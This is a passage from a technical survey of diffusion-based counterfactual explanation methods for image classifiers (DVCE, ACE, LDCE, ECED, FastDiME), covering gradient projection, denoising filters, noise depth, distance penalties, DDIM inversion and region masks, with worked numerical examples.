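An adversarially robust classifier is trained to withstand adversarial perturbations. Many tiny adjustments to an image barely change the classifier's score, so its gradient tends to point to visible features. In the ladybug experiment, using a robust classifier produced a recognisable weevil. But robust classifiers are usually less accurate, and an auditor examining a particular ordinary classifier can't replace it with a robust one.

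### A direction borrowed from a robust classifier

Augustin and colleagues' method, DVCE, uses the robust classifier as a helper. It also fixes a more mundane problem, which is that gradients from different images and classifiers differ greatly in size. DVCE scales the class gradient $g$ and the gradient of the distance to the original to length 1 before combining them:

$$\mu\;\longrightarrow\;\mu+\Sigma\,\|\mu\|_2\left(C_c\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}-C_d\,\frac{\nabla_{x_t}d(x,\hat x_0)}{\|\nabla_{x_t}d(x,\hat x_0)\|_2}\right).$$

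The distance $d$ is the sum of absolute pixel differences. The weights are $C_c=0.1$ and $C_d=0.15$ for every image and classifier. Without this scaling, Augustin and colleagues could not find weights that worked across images. They adapted an earlier editing method and used it to turn a weasel into a guinea pig. Six combinations of weights gave target probabilities from 0.05 to 0.97, while DVCE reached 1.00 with its fixed weights.

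Like the logit in DiME, a gradient scaled to length 1 can keep changing the image long after the prediction has flipped, and only the distance term limits the change. Scaling also doesn't prevent invisible changes, since the Swin Transformer's edits failed even with it.

For an ordinary classifier, DVCE therefore changes the direction of the class gradient as well. Let $v$ be the audited classifier's gradient and $w$ the robust classifier's, both for the target class. DVCE imagines a cone around $v$ that contains every direction within an angle $\alpha$ of 30 degrees, and projects $w$ onto it:

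$$P(w)=\begin{cases}\langle u,w\rangle\,u & \text{if the angle between } v \text{ and } w \text{ exceeds } \alpha,\\ w & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

$$u=\cos\alpha\,\frac{v}{\|v\|_2}+\sin\alpha\,\frac{w_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|_2}.$$

Here $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ at right angles to $v$, and $u$ is the unit vector on the edge of the cone, on the side nearest to $w$.

In two dimensions, if the audited classifier's gradient is $v=(1,0)$ and the robust classifier's is $w=(1,2)$, they are 63 degrees apart. The part of $w$ at right angles to $v$ is $(0,2)$, so $u=(\cos 30°,\sin 30°)=(0.866,\,0.5)$. The inner product of $u$ and $w$ is 0.866 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.866, so the projection is 1.866 × (0.866, 0.5), or about (1.62, 0.93). DVCE then scales this to length 1, which gives $u$ again. So whenever $w$ lies outside the cone and less than 120 degrees from $v$, the guidance points exactly 30 degrees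 away from $v$, and the robust classifier determines only the direction of the part at right angles to $v$.

$w$ nearly always lies outside the cone. Farid and colleagues measured the angle between the two gradients over 100 steps for each of 100 images, and 97.73% of the pairs were more than 60 degrees apart. This is unsurprising because two unrelated directions in a space with 196,608 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

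Augustin and colleagues tried angles from 1 to 50 degrees on ConvNeXt, another ordinary ImageNet classifier. At 15 degrees or less, the edited images often showed no features of the target class, while at 30 degrees or more they all did. They chose 30 degrees to stay close to the gradient of the classifier they wanted to explain. The sideways part makes up a quarter of the guidance vector's length at 15 degrees and half at 30, so the visible features appeared only as the robust classifier's contribution grew.

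### Does the projection always raise the audited score?

Augustin and colleagues claim that, for any cone angle below 90 degrees, the projected gradient always points in a direction that increases the audited classifier's log-probability for the target class, but not necessarily the robust classifier's. The printed formula has nearly the opposite property.

If the two gradients are $\theta$ degrees apart, the factor $\langle u,w\rangle$ equals $\|w\|_2\cos(\theta-\alpha)$. With $\alpha$ at 30 degrees, the factor is negative once $\theta$ exceeds 120 degrees. The projection then points along $-u$, 150 degrees from the audited gradient, so a small step along it lowers the audited score. For example, $v=(1,0)$ and $w=(-2,1)$ are 153 degrees apart. The factor is −2 × 0.866 + 1 × 0.5 = −1.232, and the projection is about (−1.07, −0.62). Scaling the projection to length 1 makes this backward step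 as long as any other step.

To first order, however, the robust classifier's score never falls, because the inner product of the projection with $w$ is $\langle u,w\rangle^2$, which can't be negative. A true projection onto the cone would return zero beyond 120 degrees, because the nearest point of the cone is then its tip. Using $u$ without the factor in front would make the claim about the audited classifier correct at every angle. It would change nothing below 120 degrees, because DVCE rescales the result anyway.

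The error probably has little effect on actual edits. The cosine of the angle between two unrelated gradients of this size typically differs from zero by about 0.002, whereas an angle of 120 degrees has a cosine of −0.5. The gradients would point that far apart only if the two classifiers strongly disagreed about what makes an image look more like the target class. That could happen if one relied on a shortcut that the other had learned to count against the class, and an auditor would particularly want the method to work in that case.

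### An attack through a denoising filter

A second robust classifier isn't always available, and training one can be difficult. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, get a similar effect by placing a diffusion model in front of the audited classifier. Their method, ACE, uses an ordinary adversarial attack to make the edit, but shows the classifier only a filtered version of the attacked image. The filter $F_\tau$ adds noise to the image up to step $\tau$ and then denoises it again. The attack looks for an image $x'$ that solves

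$$\arg\min_{x'}\;L_{\text{class}}\big(F_\tau(x');y'\big)+\lambda_d\,d(x',x).$$

The class loss compares the classifier's output with the target class $y'$, and $d$ penalises distance from the original $x$. If $x'$ contains only a fine adversarial pattern, the filter removes most of it and the classifier's prediction stays the same. The attack can therefore lower the loss only through changes that survive the filter, which tend to be larger and smoother. This process doesn't change the audited classifier's weights or accuracy.

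For CelebA, ACE adds noise to the image for only 5 of 50 steps. On the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, the signal level a tenth of the way through is about 0.9, and the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 on the scale from −1 to 1. That is about 40 grey levels, far more than a typical adversarial perturbation changes any pixel, but the layout of a face is still easy to recover. ACE uses 5 of 25 steps for the larger CelebA-HQ images and 5 of 100 for street scenes.

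The attack is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the image along the loss gradient. Attackers normally cap the total change so that it stays invisible, but Jeanneret and colleagues remove the cap and take 50 attack steps. Unlike in DiME, the gradient goes back through the whole denoising run at each step, which is practical only because the run has just 5 passes. One edit therefore needs 250 denoising passes, plus the backpropagation through them. Inpainting then restores the regions that the attack barely changed.

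ACE flipped at least 95% of predictions on each dataset in its own tests. On CelebA smiles, the version that measures distance by absolute pixel differences had an FID of 1.27, compared with 3.17 for DiME. Much of the improvement may come from the restored pixels, so Jeanneret and colleagues also computed the FID between the edits of one half of the dataset and the originals of the other half. The gap was smaller on this measure, with 3.97 for ACE and 4.89 for DiME.

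The shallow filter seems to limit ACE on ImageNet. Farid and colleagues ran ACE between pairs of similar classes with a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. The same version flipped 47% of predictions between zebras and sorrel horses, 77% between cheetahs and cougars, and 85% between Egyptian and Persian cats. A version with squared pixel differences did better, at 81%, 95% and 97%. In their examples, ACE barely changed the photographs, which made it hard to tell what had influenced the classifier. Turning a zebra into a horse means removing stripes from the whole animal, and a pass that keeps most of the image intact can't easily do that. Farid and colleagues were comparing ACE with their own method, but the result is consistent with ACE's design.

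The filter is also not guaranteed to work. The attack can use gradients computed through the filter, so it may find a pattern that survives denoising but means nothing to a person.

### Keeping the gradient where the diffusion model agrees

Farid and colleagues use the diffusion model's own knowledge of the target class as a check. Their method, LDCE, works on latents and needs a diffusion model that accepts a condition, either a class label or a text such as "a photo of a golf ball". At each location $i$ in the latent, LDCE compares the audited classifier's gradient with that of the diffusion model's implicit classifier, given by the difference between the noise predicted with and without the condition:

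$$a_i=\angle\Big[\big(-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{z_t}\log p(y'\mid\hat x_0)\big)_i,\;\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big)_i\Big].$$

If the angle $a_i$ is at most a threshold $\gamma$, LDCE keeps the classifier's gradient at that location; otherwise, it sets the gradient to zero. Farid and colleagues chose thresholds between 45 and 55 degrees by hand after trying settings on 10 to 20 examples.

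The same two arrows can illustrate LDCE, with $(1,0)$ for the audited classifier and $(1,2)$ for the diffusion model's class signal. They are 63 degrees apart, so with a threshold of 50 degrees LDCE discards the gradient at that location. If the class signal were $(1,1)$, the angle would be 45 degrees and LDCE would keep $(1,0)$ unchanged. DVCE would turn $(1,0)$ towards its helper's arrow in both cases.

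The test is strict, but some noise still gets through. The text version of LDCE uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model whose latent holds four numbers at each location. Two random directions in four dimensions are within 50 degrees of each other about 12% of the time, so about that share of locations would pass by chance if the classifier's gradient were unrelated to the diffusion model's class signal.

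After filtering the classifier's gradient, LDCE scales what remains to a fixed length, as DVCE does, and adds it to the unconditional noise prediction along with a distance term. The text or label therefore determines which parts of the gradient are used but, apart from a scaling factor, doesn't directly affect the image.

Farid and colleagues tested the filter with a ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet images, using two diffusion models:

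| Diffusion model | Consensus filter | Flip rate | FID (lower is more realistic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet class labels | off | 98.4% | 21.7 |
| Trained on ImageNet class labels | on | 83.1% | 14.0 |
| Text-conditioned, not trained on ImageNet | off | 98.5% | 38.0 |
| Text-conditioned, not trained on ImageNet | on | 84.4% | 21.0 |

The filter makes the images considerably more realistic but lowers the flip rate by about 15 percentage points. The edits were visible even without it but tended to be blurred and unrealistic, so the filter mainly cleans them up. Farid and colleagues got imperceptible changes when they followed the classifier's gradient in the autoencoder's latent space without diffusion, and more meaningful changes when they added the diffusion model.

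The comparison between LDCE and DVCE differs between versions of the paper. In the 2023 preprint, DVCE flipped 84.0% of predictions with an FID of 23.9. In the 2024 revision, it flipped 99.6% with an FID of 15.1, so LDCE's advantage in realism had almost disappeared and DVCE flipped far more predictions. But LDCE was faster in a timing test from the preprint, where it made four text-guided edits in 156 seconds, compared with 210 seconds for four DVCE edits and 184 seconds for a single ACE edit.

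### The helper's share in the edit

Each of these methods uses another model to determine which changes count as meaningful, so the edits may reflect the features that model associates with the target class. An auditor could then mistake those features for ones the audited classifier relies on.

This objection applies especially to DVCE. The part of the guidance along the audited classifier's gradient can raise the score through invisible changes, as happened with the ladybug, while the part perpendicular to it can add a weevil's legs and snout based on the robust classifier. The final image then shows a weevil and gets a high probability from the audited classifier, but the visible features may have contributed little to that probability.

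Farid and colleagues tested this by removing the audited classifier from DVCE and guiding the edit with the robust one alone. In their examples, which include a tench turned into an eel and a bulbul turned into a goldfinch, the results looked very similar to the full method's. They conclude that the robust model confounds DVCE's explanations, so the new features can't be attributed to the audited classifier. The results could also be similar because both classifiers rely on the same features, but the comparison shows that an auditor can't tell from the image which classifier the new features came from.

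Augustin and colleagues found evidence to the contrary when they combined three ordinary classifiers with three robust helpers on two photographs. For a given audited classifier, changing the helper altered the edit about as little as changing the random noise did. This result would be more reassuring if the helpers had been more varied. All three were ImageNet classifiers with the same kind of robust training, so they may represent each class in the same way.

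One of DVCE's ImageNet results is a better argument for it. Edits towards "granny smith", a green apple, contain added lettering when the robust ResNet-50 alone guides them, but not when the audited classifier is a Swin Transformer or ConvNeXt. The audited classifier can apparently keep at least some of the robust classifier's spurious features out of the edit. In other cases the source of a feature is unclear. Edits towards "white shark" showed diving-cage bars both with the robust classifier alone and with the ordinary ones, so the bars could have come from either.

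These comparisons all rest on a handful of images. In DVCE's user study, 20 people judged 62.0% of its edits to contain meaningful features of the target class, but the study doesn't add to this evidence because it used a robust classifier without the cone projection. There is also reason to expect the helper and the audited classifier to differ systematically. *DiG IN* (Augustin, 2024) generated images on which a robust and a standard classifier disagree, and these reflected the robust classifier's stronger reliance on shape. A robust helper is therefore likely to make a texture shortcut less visible in the edits.

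The same objection can be made to LDCE, whose helper also has its own representation of the class. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can suppress the audited classifier's signal, but reply that it can't add features, as DVCE's robust classifier can. This is true of the filter itself, because it only lets through parts of the audited classifier's gradient. But the rescaling afterwards strengthens whatever is left. If an eighth of the locations pass and the gradient is equally strong everywhere, the gradient at each remaining location becomes almost three times as strong as it would have been without the filter. The unconditional diffusion model can also add features when it completes a partial change in the way most typical of its training images. This second effect occurs in every method that uses diffusion.

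Suppressing gradients that reflect what the classifier really uses is also a serious fault in an audit. Suppose a classifier treats a surgeon's ink marks as a sign of a malignant skin lesion. If the diffusion model has not learned that association, its class signal will match the classifier's gradient at the ink only by chance, and the filter will remove most of the gradient there. The edit then changes only the lesion, and the classifier looks better than it is. If the diffusion model has learned the association from similar images, the filter keeps the gradient at the ink. LDCE is therefore best at revealing shortcuts that its diffusion model has also learned. Scans pose a more basic problem. Farid and colleagues warn that general-purpose diffusion models may do poorly on biomedical images, and a model that hasn't learned what an enlarged heart looks like is a poor guide to which gradients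 are meaningful.

Farid and colleagues also note that edits started from different random noise differ, so a feature suppressed in one may appear in another. Repeating the edit should help when the filter removes a feature by chance, but much less when the diffusion model consistently fails to connect the feature with the class. They say the filter has only a small effect on the edits' content, but it prevents about 15% of predictions from flipping. Some of the lost flips were probably adversarial, while others may have depended on real cues that the diffusion model did not recognise.

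ACE largely avoids this problem because its diffusion model, which filters the edit, does not steer it towards any class. The filter tends to keep changes that resemble the model's training images, regardless of class. It may still remove fine textures that the classifier uses.

### An attack confined to the object

In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) try to do without a class-specific helper by concentrating the attack on part of the image. They argue that an attack spread over the whole image can change the prediction while altering each part too little for anyone to notice. Their method, ECED, computes a heat map of the regions that matter most for the original class and marks everything above a threshold as foreground. It then repeatedly generates an image with a latent diffusion model, computes the classifier's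 gradient with respect to the latent, sets this gradient to zero outside the foreground, and uses the rest to update the latent. Removing part of the gradient makes each step less efficient, so the attack needs more steps, and their changes accumulate in the foreground until they become visible.

Luu and colleagues prove that the pruned gradient is always less than 90 degrees from the full one, so a small enough step along it still moves the prediction towards the target. If $m$ is the mask and $g$ the full gradient, the pruned gradient is $m\odot g$, and the cosine of the angle between the two is

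$$\frac{\langle g,\,m\odot g\rangle}{\|g\|_2\,\|m\odot g\|_2}=\frac{\|m\odot g\|_2}{\|g\|_2},$$

which is positive as long as some of the gradient survives. For a gradient of (3, 4), dropping the second entry leaves (3, 0), with a cosine of 0.6 and an angle of 53 degrees. DVCE's printed formula can't guarantee this. But the proof only concerns whether the score rises, and an adversarial perturbation inside the foreground would satisfy it equally well.

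The meaningful features in ECED's edits must therefore come largely from the diffusion model, which receives a text description of the target class at every denoising step. In one example, an Egyptian cat becomes a Persian cat with longer, fluffier fur. Luu and colleagues take this to mean that the classifier would label the cat Persian if it had such fur, but the text alone could have produced the fur. They criticise DVCE because its robust classifier may obscure what the audited classifier contributes, but ECED's prompt can obscure it too. The prompt can also do so more directly than the condition in LDCE, which serves only as a filter. Farid and colleagues' test could be repeated on ECED by switching off the audited classifier's gradient and keeping the prompt, which would show how much of the change in fur was due to the classifier.

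## Choosing the noise depth and recovering the original image

How much an edit can change the image depends on the noise depth as well as on what steers the edit. A little noise leaves almost the whole photograph intact, so the denoiser can alter only fine detail. It can draw new shapes when there is a lot of noise, but it must also regenerate whatever the noise destroyed, including parts that should have stayed the same.

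The original image fades quickly in the standard 1,000-step schedule of Ho and colleagues. With pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, the noising formula at step 100 multiplies every pixel by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. At step 300, the factor is 0.63 and the standard deviation is 0.78. By step 500, they are 0.28 and 0.96.

Large shapes survive more noise than small ones because noise averages out over an area. Suppose two regions of a photograph differ in brightness by 0.5. At half depth the difference is 0.14, far less than the noise in a single pixel. But averaging over a patch of 32 × 32 pixels reduces the noise to 0.03, well below the difference. A detail a few pixels wide is too small for this averaging, so the denoiser can't recover it reliably. Jeanneret and colleagues saw this in DiME's edits, which kept the coarse structure of the faces but slightly altered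 pendants and shapes unusual for the dataset, such as hands.

### Published depths

The main methods start from very different depths:

| Method and images | Steps | Share of the schedule | Factor on the original, standard schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, CelebA | 5 of 50 | 10% | 0.95 |
| ACE, CelebA-HQ and ImageNet | 5 of 25 | 20% | 0.81 |
| DiME, CelebA | 60 of 200 | 30% | 0.63 |
| FastDiME, medical images | 160 of 400 | 40% | 0.44 |
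| DVCE, ImageNet | 100 of 200 | 50% | 0.28 |

The last column is only a rough guide. Not every model uses the standard schedule, so signal levels are a safer basis for comparison than step counts. DiME's model, for instance, has 500 training steps. If its variances also ran from 0.0001 to 0.02, with no adjustment for the smaller number of steps, the factor at 30% would be 0.79 instead of 0.63. Zeng and colleagues run FiRe at a single noise level, which corresponds to about 19% of the standard schedule.

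In the supplement to their paper, Jeanneret and colleagues varied DiME's noise depth on a small set of CelebA faces. The table below gives their measurements, except for the last column, which follows from the design of DiME's nested runs. Every measurement except the flip rate covers only the images that flipped the classifier's decision.

| Depth, of 200 steps | Flip rate | Mean target-class probability | Mean pixel difference | FID | Denoising passes per attempt |
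|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92.4% | 0.90 | 0.0406 | 20.2 | 1,275 |
| 60 | 97.9% | 0.92 | 0.0430 | 20.9 | 1,830 |
| 70 | 99.7% | 0.95 | 0.0479 | 23.2 | 2,485 |

Going from 50 to 70 steps flips nearly all the remaining predictions, but the edits move 18% further from the originals and take almost twice as much computation. A deeper start both leaves more room for change and gives DiME more guided steps, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

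Augustin and colleagues compared starting points at 25, 50 and 75% of the noise schedule on four ImageNet photographs, using the Swin Transformer and the cone projection. The target probabilities were 0.98 or 0.99 at 50%, and between 0.97 and 0.99 at 75%. At 25% they ranged from 0.76, for a Siamese cat turned into an Egyptian cat, to 0.99, for a jellyfish turned into a sea anemone. The jellyfish edit got its highest probability at this shallowest depth. Judging mainly from how the four pictures looked, the team chose 50% because it seemed to balance closeness to the original, realism and visible class features.

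Settings that work on one dataset may fail on another. When Jeanneret and colleagues ran DiME with its default settings on the larger CelebA-HQ images, it flipped only 41% of predictions. They raised the rate to 97% by increasing the class weight. On street scenes, a shallower start, at 45 of 200 steps, gave better images, but the flip rate didn't rise above 90.5%. ACE needs so little noise that they trained its street-scene model on only the first quarter of the noising process. That model can't generate a picture from pure noise, but it is lighter than a full one.

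Noise depth also affects how much repeated edits of the same image differ. The perceptual distance between runs was 0.213 for DiME and 0.110 for ACE without the inpainting step that restores its backgrounds. Jeanneret and colleagues attribute the gap to DiME's greater depth. Variety helps an auditor if different runs reveal different cues, but some of DiME's variety came from changes to backgrounds that should have stayed the same.

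The number of denoising steps matters even at a fixed depth. ACE attacks the image through a coarse denoising run of 5 steps. When Jeanneret and colleagues passed the attacked CelebA images through the diffusion model again with the same coarse steps, 99.97% of the smile predictions flipped. With all the model's steps, the flip rate fell to 93.4%, while the FID improved from 8.3 to 2.6. They had expected the drop because the attack was run only through the coarse version. About one flip in fifteen therefore depended on the number of steps.

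### Distance terms

A lower noise depth limits every kind of change. A distance term is more selective because it pulls the image back towards the original at each step while the class gradient pushes it away. This lets DVCE keep some resemblance to the photograph even when it starts at 75% depth, where the standard schedule leaves only 6% of each pixel's original value.

The simplest term adds up pixel differences, either absolute or squared. Changing one pixel by 0.5 and changing fifty pixels by 0.01 give the same absolute penalty, 0.5, but the squared penalties are 0.25 and 0.005. A squared penalty therefore strongly favours spreading a change thinly over many pixels. An absolute penalty has the same size of gradient for small and large differences, so it tends to remove small stray changes entirely. Jeanneret and colleagues found that ACE's edits were more local with absolute differences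 and broader with squared ones.

Neither penalty is better for every task. On CelebA, Weng and colleagues measured ACE's flip rates for smiling at 97.6% with absolute differences and 84.3% with squared ones. For age, the rates were 96.2% and 77.5%. The ACE paper reports higher rates for the squared version, which also did better than the absolute one on ImageNet. The penalties have different weights, 0.001 for absolute differences and 0.1 for squared ones, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the penalty's form.

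A pixel term helps preserve colours, positions and the background, but it doesn't account for the importance of a change. If removing a device changes 2% of an X-ray's pixels by an average of 0.5, the penalty is the same as for brightening the entire scan by 0.01, which is little more than one grey level. The term also penalises harmless shifts, such as a patch of hair moving sideways by a pixel, because many pixel values change even though the picture looks the same.

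Perceptual terms, which DiME and FastDiME use for faces, handle the shifted hair better, but they preserve only the features that the underlying image-recognition network detects. A network trained on everyday photographs may barely respond to a faint shadow on a lung. Weng and colleagues left out the perceptual term for medical images and used only absolute pixel differences.

The pixel penalty also depends on which version of the edited image is compared with the original. On faces, DiME and FastDiME use the noisy image. At 30% depth on the standard schedule, a pixel with an original value of 0.5 ends up below that value in 59% of draws and above it in 41%, even without an edit. The penalty therefore reacts mostly to noise at first and becomes informative only as the noise fades, though its small weight limits the harm. DVCE and the medical version of FastDiME use the denoised estimate,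 which removes the noise. But this estimate is blurred early on, so the penalty also reacts to detail that hasn't been recovered yet.

A stronger distance term can also suppress the change the auditor wants to see. Augustin and colleagues tried weights from 0.05 to 0.25 in DVCE and found class features at every setting, so their choice of 0.15 isn't critical for the images they show. Changing a shortcut that covers a large area, such as the overall brightness of a scan, would increase a pixel penalty more than changing a small one, so the penalty would steer the edit away from the large shortcut.

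### Inversion with a deterministic sampler

If an auditor adds random noise to a photograph, the denoiser may not recover the original, and a distance term can only reduce this problem. Diff-SCM instead uses inversion, which starts denoising from the noise that encodes the photograph.

This requires a sampler without randomness. The usual choice is the denoising diffusion implicit model (DDIM), which works with an ordinary trained denoiser. *Cycle Diffusion Model for Counterfactual Image Generation* (2025) gives its step, here in the notation used so far:

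$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c).$$

The sampler computes the denoised estimate $\hat x_0$ and mixes it again with the predicted noise, in the proportions of the next, less noisy level. It draws no fresh noise, so the same starting point always leads to the same image. Solving the equation for $x_t$ gives the step in the noising direction:

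$$x_t=\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}}\;x_{t-1}+\left(\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}-\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t\,(1-\bar\alpha_{t-1})}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}}\right)\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c).$$

The unknown $x_t$ also appears on the right, inside the network. In practice, one evaluates the network at $x_{t-1}$ and relies on neighbouring noise levels being similar. Inversion then proceeds as follows:

1. Start from the original photograph and predict the noise in it.
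2. Insert this prediction into the formula to get the image at the next noise level.
3. Repeat until the image reaches the wanted depth, which is often the end of the schedule.

For example, the pixel with a value of 1.1 at a signal level of 0.64 and a noise prediction of 0.4 has a denoised estimate of 1.075. One large DDIM step to a signal level of 0.81 gives 0.9 × 1.075 + 0.436 × 0.4 = 1.142. Going back with the same prediction returns exactly 1.1. But if the network predicts 0.45 for the less noisy image, the backward step gives 1.111. The next step starts from this wrong value, so errors can build up. Smaller steps reduce the error because the two noise levels are closer together, but they take more passes through the network.

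*Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) describes how counterfactual methods use inversion. They invert the image to noise under its actual attributes, change an attribute, and denoise from that noise under the new attributes, with guidance. The noise carries over whatever the attributes don't describe, such as a patient's individual anatomy.

Strong guidance can magnify the errors, because it exaggerates the difference between the noise predictions with and without the condition. At a guidance strength of $w=2$, an error of 0.01 in the prediction with the condition and −0.01 in the one without it combine to 3 × 0.01 − 2 × (−0.01) = 0.05. If both errors are 0.01, the result is only 0.01, so the harm depends on how much the two errors differ.

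Inversion and denoising often use different noise predictions. If inversion runs without guidance and denoising runs with it, the image drifts even without an attribute change. In the earlier example, guidance raised the noise prediction from 0.4 to 0.6, and noise from an inversion that used 0.4 can't compensate for the difference.

### Repairs to inversion

Null-text optimisation, a technique from text-guided photo editing, deals with this mismatch. It first inverts the image without guidance and records every intermediate noisy image. Then it denoises with guidance, using the numerical code for an empty text to represent "no condition". At each step, it adjusts this code until the result matches the recorded image. Because the recorded path started at the original, the guided path ends close to it. The edit reuses the adjusted codes with a new description. Each image needs its own optimisation,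 and nothing guarantees that the guided path stays close to the recorded one once the description changes.

Exactly invertible samplers remove the approximation itself. One design carries two copies of the noisy image, $x$ and $y$, and updates each with a noise prediction made from the other:

$$x'=a\,x+b\,\epsilon_\theta(y),\qquad y'=a\,y+b\,\epsilon_\theta(x').$$

To undo the step, the sampler computes $y=(y'-b\,\epsilon_\theta(x'))/a$ and then $x=(x'-b\,\epsilon_\theta(y))/a$. Each calculation runs the network on an image the sampler already has, so the only errors come from rounding. Each step takes two network passes. Recovery is this accurate only if both directions use the same condition and guidance strength. In a latent diffusion model, the sampler recovers the latent but not the exact photograph, because compressing and decoding a photograph changes it slightly.

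A diffusion autoencoder changes the model instead of the sampler. Sobieski and Biecek (2024) explain in *Global Counterfactual Directions* that an encoder first turns the image into a short semantic code, typically of 512 numbers, which conditions the denoiser. The encoder and denoiser are trained together, so the code comes to hold the information most useful for denoising. DDIM inversion conditioned on this code then produces a second code, a noise image the same size as the original. Decoding the two codes together reconstructs the original image.

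Sobieski and Biecek edit the image by shifting its semantic code in a chosen direction while keeping the noise code fixed. Changing only the noise code affects small details, such as earrings or the arrangement of individual hairs, so an inversion error should disturb these details more than the face itself. The diffusion model is conditioned directly on the semantic code, so the method doesn't need to amplify the difference between two noise predictions. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) uses the same design to explain networks that predict a number instead of a class.

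If a small shortcut ends up mainly in the noise code, shifting the semantic code won't remove it, and the auditor may wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores it. The fixed noise code can also clash with the edited content, because the inversion computed that noise code for the original semantic code.

### Reconstructing without an edit

An auditor can measure how much the generator alone changes the classifier's output by running the procedure without making the edit. Suppose a classifier gives an X-ray a 0.80 probability of an enlarged heart. After an edit that removes the pacemaker, the probability is 0.55, but an unedited reconstruction gets 0.65. Of the 0.25 drop, 0.15 comes from the reconstruction and 0.10 from removing the pacemaker. This subtraction assumes that the two effects are additive, and it works best if the edit and the reconstruction use the same noise.

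Averaging over many images doesn't replace this control. If the reconstruction raises some probabilities and lowers others, the shifts cancel in a signed average but not in an average of absolute changes. Even in a signed average they may not cancel, because a denoiser that smooths every scan a little will push a texture-sensitive classifier in the same direction each time.

DiME's unguided runs still flipped 8.6% of predictions. Among the flipped images, Jeanneret and colleagues measured a mean pixel difference from the original of 0.0492 without guidance and 0.0430 with the full method. The guided faces were closer to the originals, presumably because removing the guidance also removed the distance terms. The few unguided images that flipped may also have drifted more than usual. A better control would keep the distance terms and switch off only the class gradient.

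Jeanneret and colleagues used a similar check to choose the noise depth for ACE. They tuned the noise so that an image and its filtered version looked alike and got the same classification. This catches reconstructions that flip a prediction, but not those that lower its probability from, say, 0.95 to 0.60, which would make the prediction much easier for the attack to flip.

The matching control for an attribute edit after inversion uses the same noise code and guidance strength as the edit but keeps the attribute at its original value. A control denoised without guidance would look more faithful to the original, but it would lack the drift that guidance causes in the edit. Copying the original pixels back outside the edit mask reduces drift there in both images, but not inside the mask.

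## Limiting the edit to part of the image

A counterfactual edit often changes several parts of an image. If an edited face has a new mouth, different hair and a slightly different background, nobody can tell by looking which change flipped the prediction. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a photograph of a jay that an earlier method edited until the classifier predicted a bulbul, another bird. The edit changed the head and feathers, but also the texture of the branch and the copyright caption.

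Sobieski and colleagues argue that such scattered changes invite confirmation bias. A person who expects a bird classifier to rely on heads will notice the new head and stop looking, even if the feathers or the caption flipped the prediction. They propose choosing a region beforehand and restricting the edit to it. For the jay, an edit to only the head and an edit to only the body each flipped the prediction to bulbul, and in both cases the auditor knows which region caused the flip.

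Their description of the unrestricted edit as "close to impossible" to explain is a little too strong, because an auditor could paste the original pixels back over different combinations of the changed parts and see when the flip disappears. With four changed parts, there are only 16 combinations to try. This would work for a caption in the corner, but less well for a head and body that changed together, because pasting leaves a seam across the bird and the classifier may react to it.

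### Masks taken from the edit itself

A simple way to confine an edit is to find where it changed the image most and undo the rest. ACE does this in a second stage, after its attack has finished. Jeanneret and colleagues added the stage because denoising can restyle a person's hair when the target is a smile. It works as follows:

1. Subtract the original from the attacked image, add up the absolute differences over the colour channels, and divide by the largest value in the image.
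2. Widen the changed areas with a square of 15 × 15 pixels and keep everything above a threshold, which is 0.15 for CelebA. The result is the edit mask.
3. Add noise to the attacked image and denoise it again. Before each denoising step, replace everything outside the mask with the original image, noised to the same level.

The last step uses RePaint, a technique for filling in missing parts of a photograph. The denoiser processes the edit and its surroundings together at every step, so it can blend them better than pasting the edit in at the end would. The mask is wide, since a single pixel above the threshold makes a patch of 225 pixels editable, out of 16,384 in a CelebA image. On CelebA smiles, this stage lowered the FID from 1.87 to 1.27 and the average number of changed facial attributes from 3.48 to 2.94.

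The classifier doesn't guide the inpainting, so the denoiser may redraw the inside of the mask in a way that loses the flip. Jeanneret and colleagues found that inpainting barely changed ACE's flip rate, which went from 99.82% to 99.86% for smiling and from 99.55% to 99.35% for age. But when Weng and colleagues added the same inpainting to FastDiME without its mask, the flip rate dropped from 99.8% to 64.0% for smiling and from 99.7% to 54.0% for age. A likely reason is that ACE's changes have already survived its denoising filter, while FastDiME's haven't gone through a similar filter.

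FastDiME therefore applies its mask during the denoising, while the classifier's gradient can still make up for whatever the mask removes. If $x$ is the original, $x_t$ the noisy edited image, $\hat x_0$ its denoised estimate and $x_t^{\text{orig}}$ the original noised to the same level, the three updates at each step are

$$M_t=\delta(\hat x_0,x),$$

$$x_t\leftarrow M_t\odot x_t+(1-M_t)\odot x_t^{\text{orig}},$$

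$$\hat x_0\leftarrow M_t\odot \hat x_0+(1-M_t)\odot x.$$

The function $\delta$ turns the difference between the estimate and the original into a mask of ones and zeros, with the same scaling and threshold as in ACE. It widens the changed areas using a square 5 pixels wide for faces and 21 pixels wide for medical images. Suppose the largest difference in a face is 0.8, which puts the threshold at 0.12. A lip pixel that has changed by 0.4 keeps its new value. A cheek pixel that has changed from 0.50 to 0.56 returns to 0.50, unless it is right next to a pixel whose change exceeds the threshold.

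The mask takes effect only halfway through the run, at step 30 of 60 for faces and step 80 of 160 for medical images. Before that, the estimate is so blurred that it differs from the original in many places the edit has not changed.

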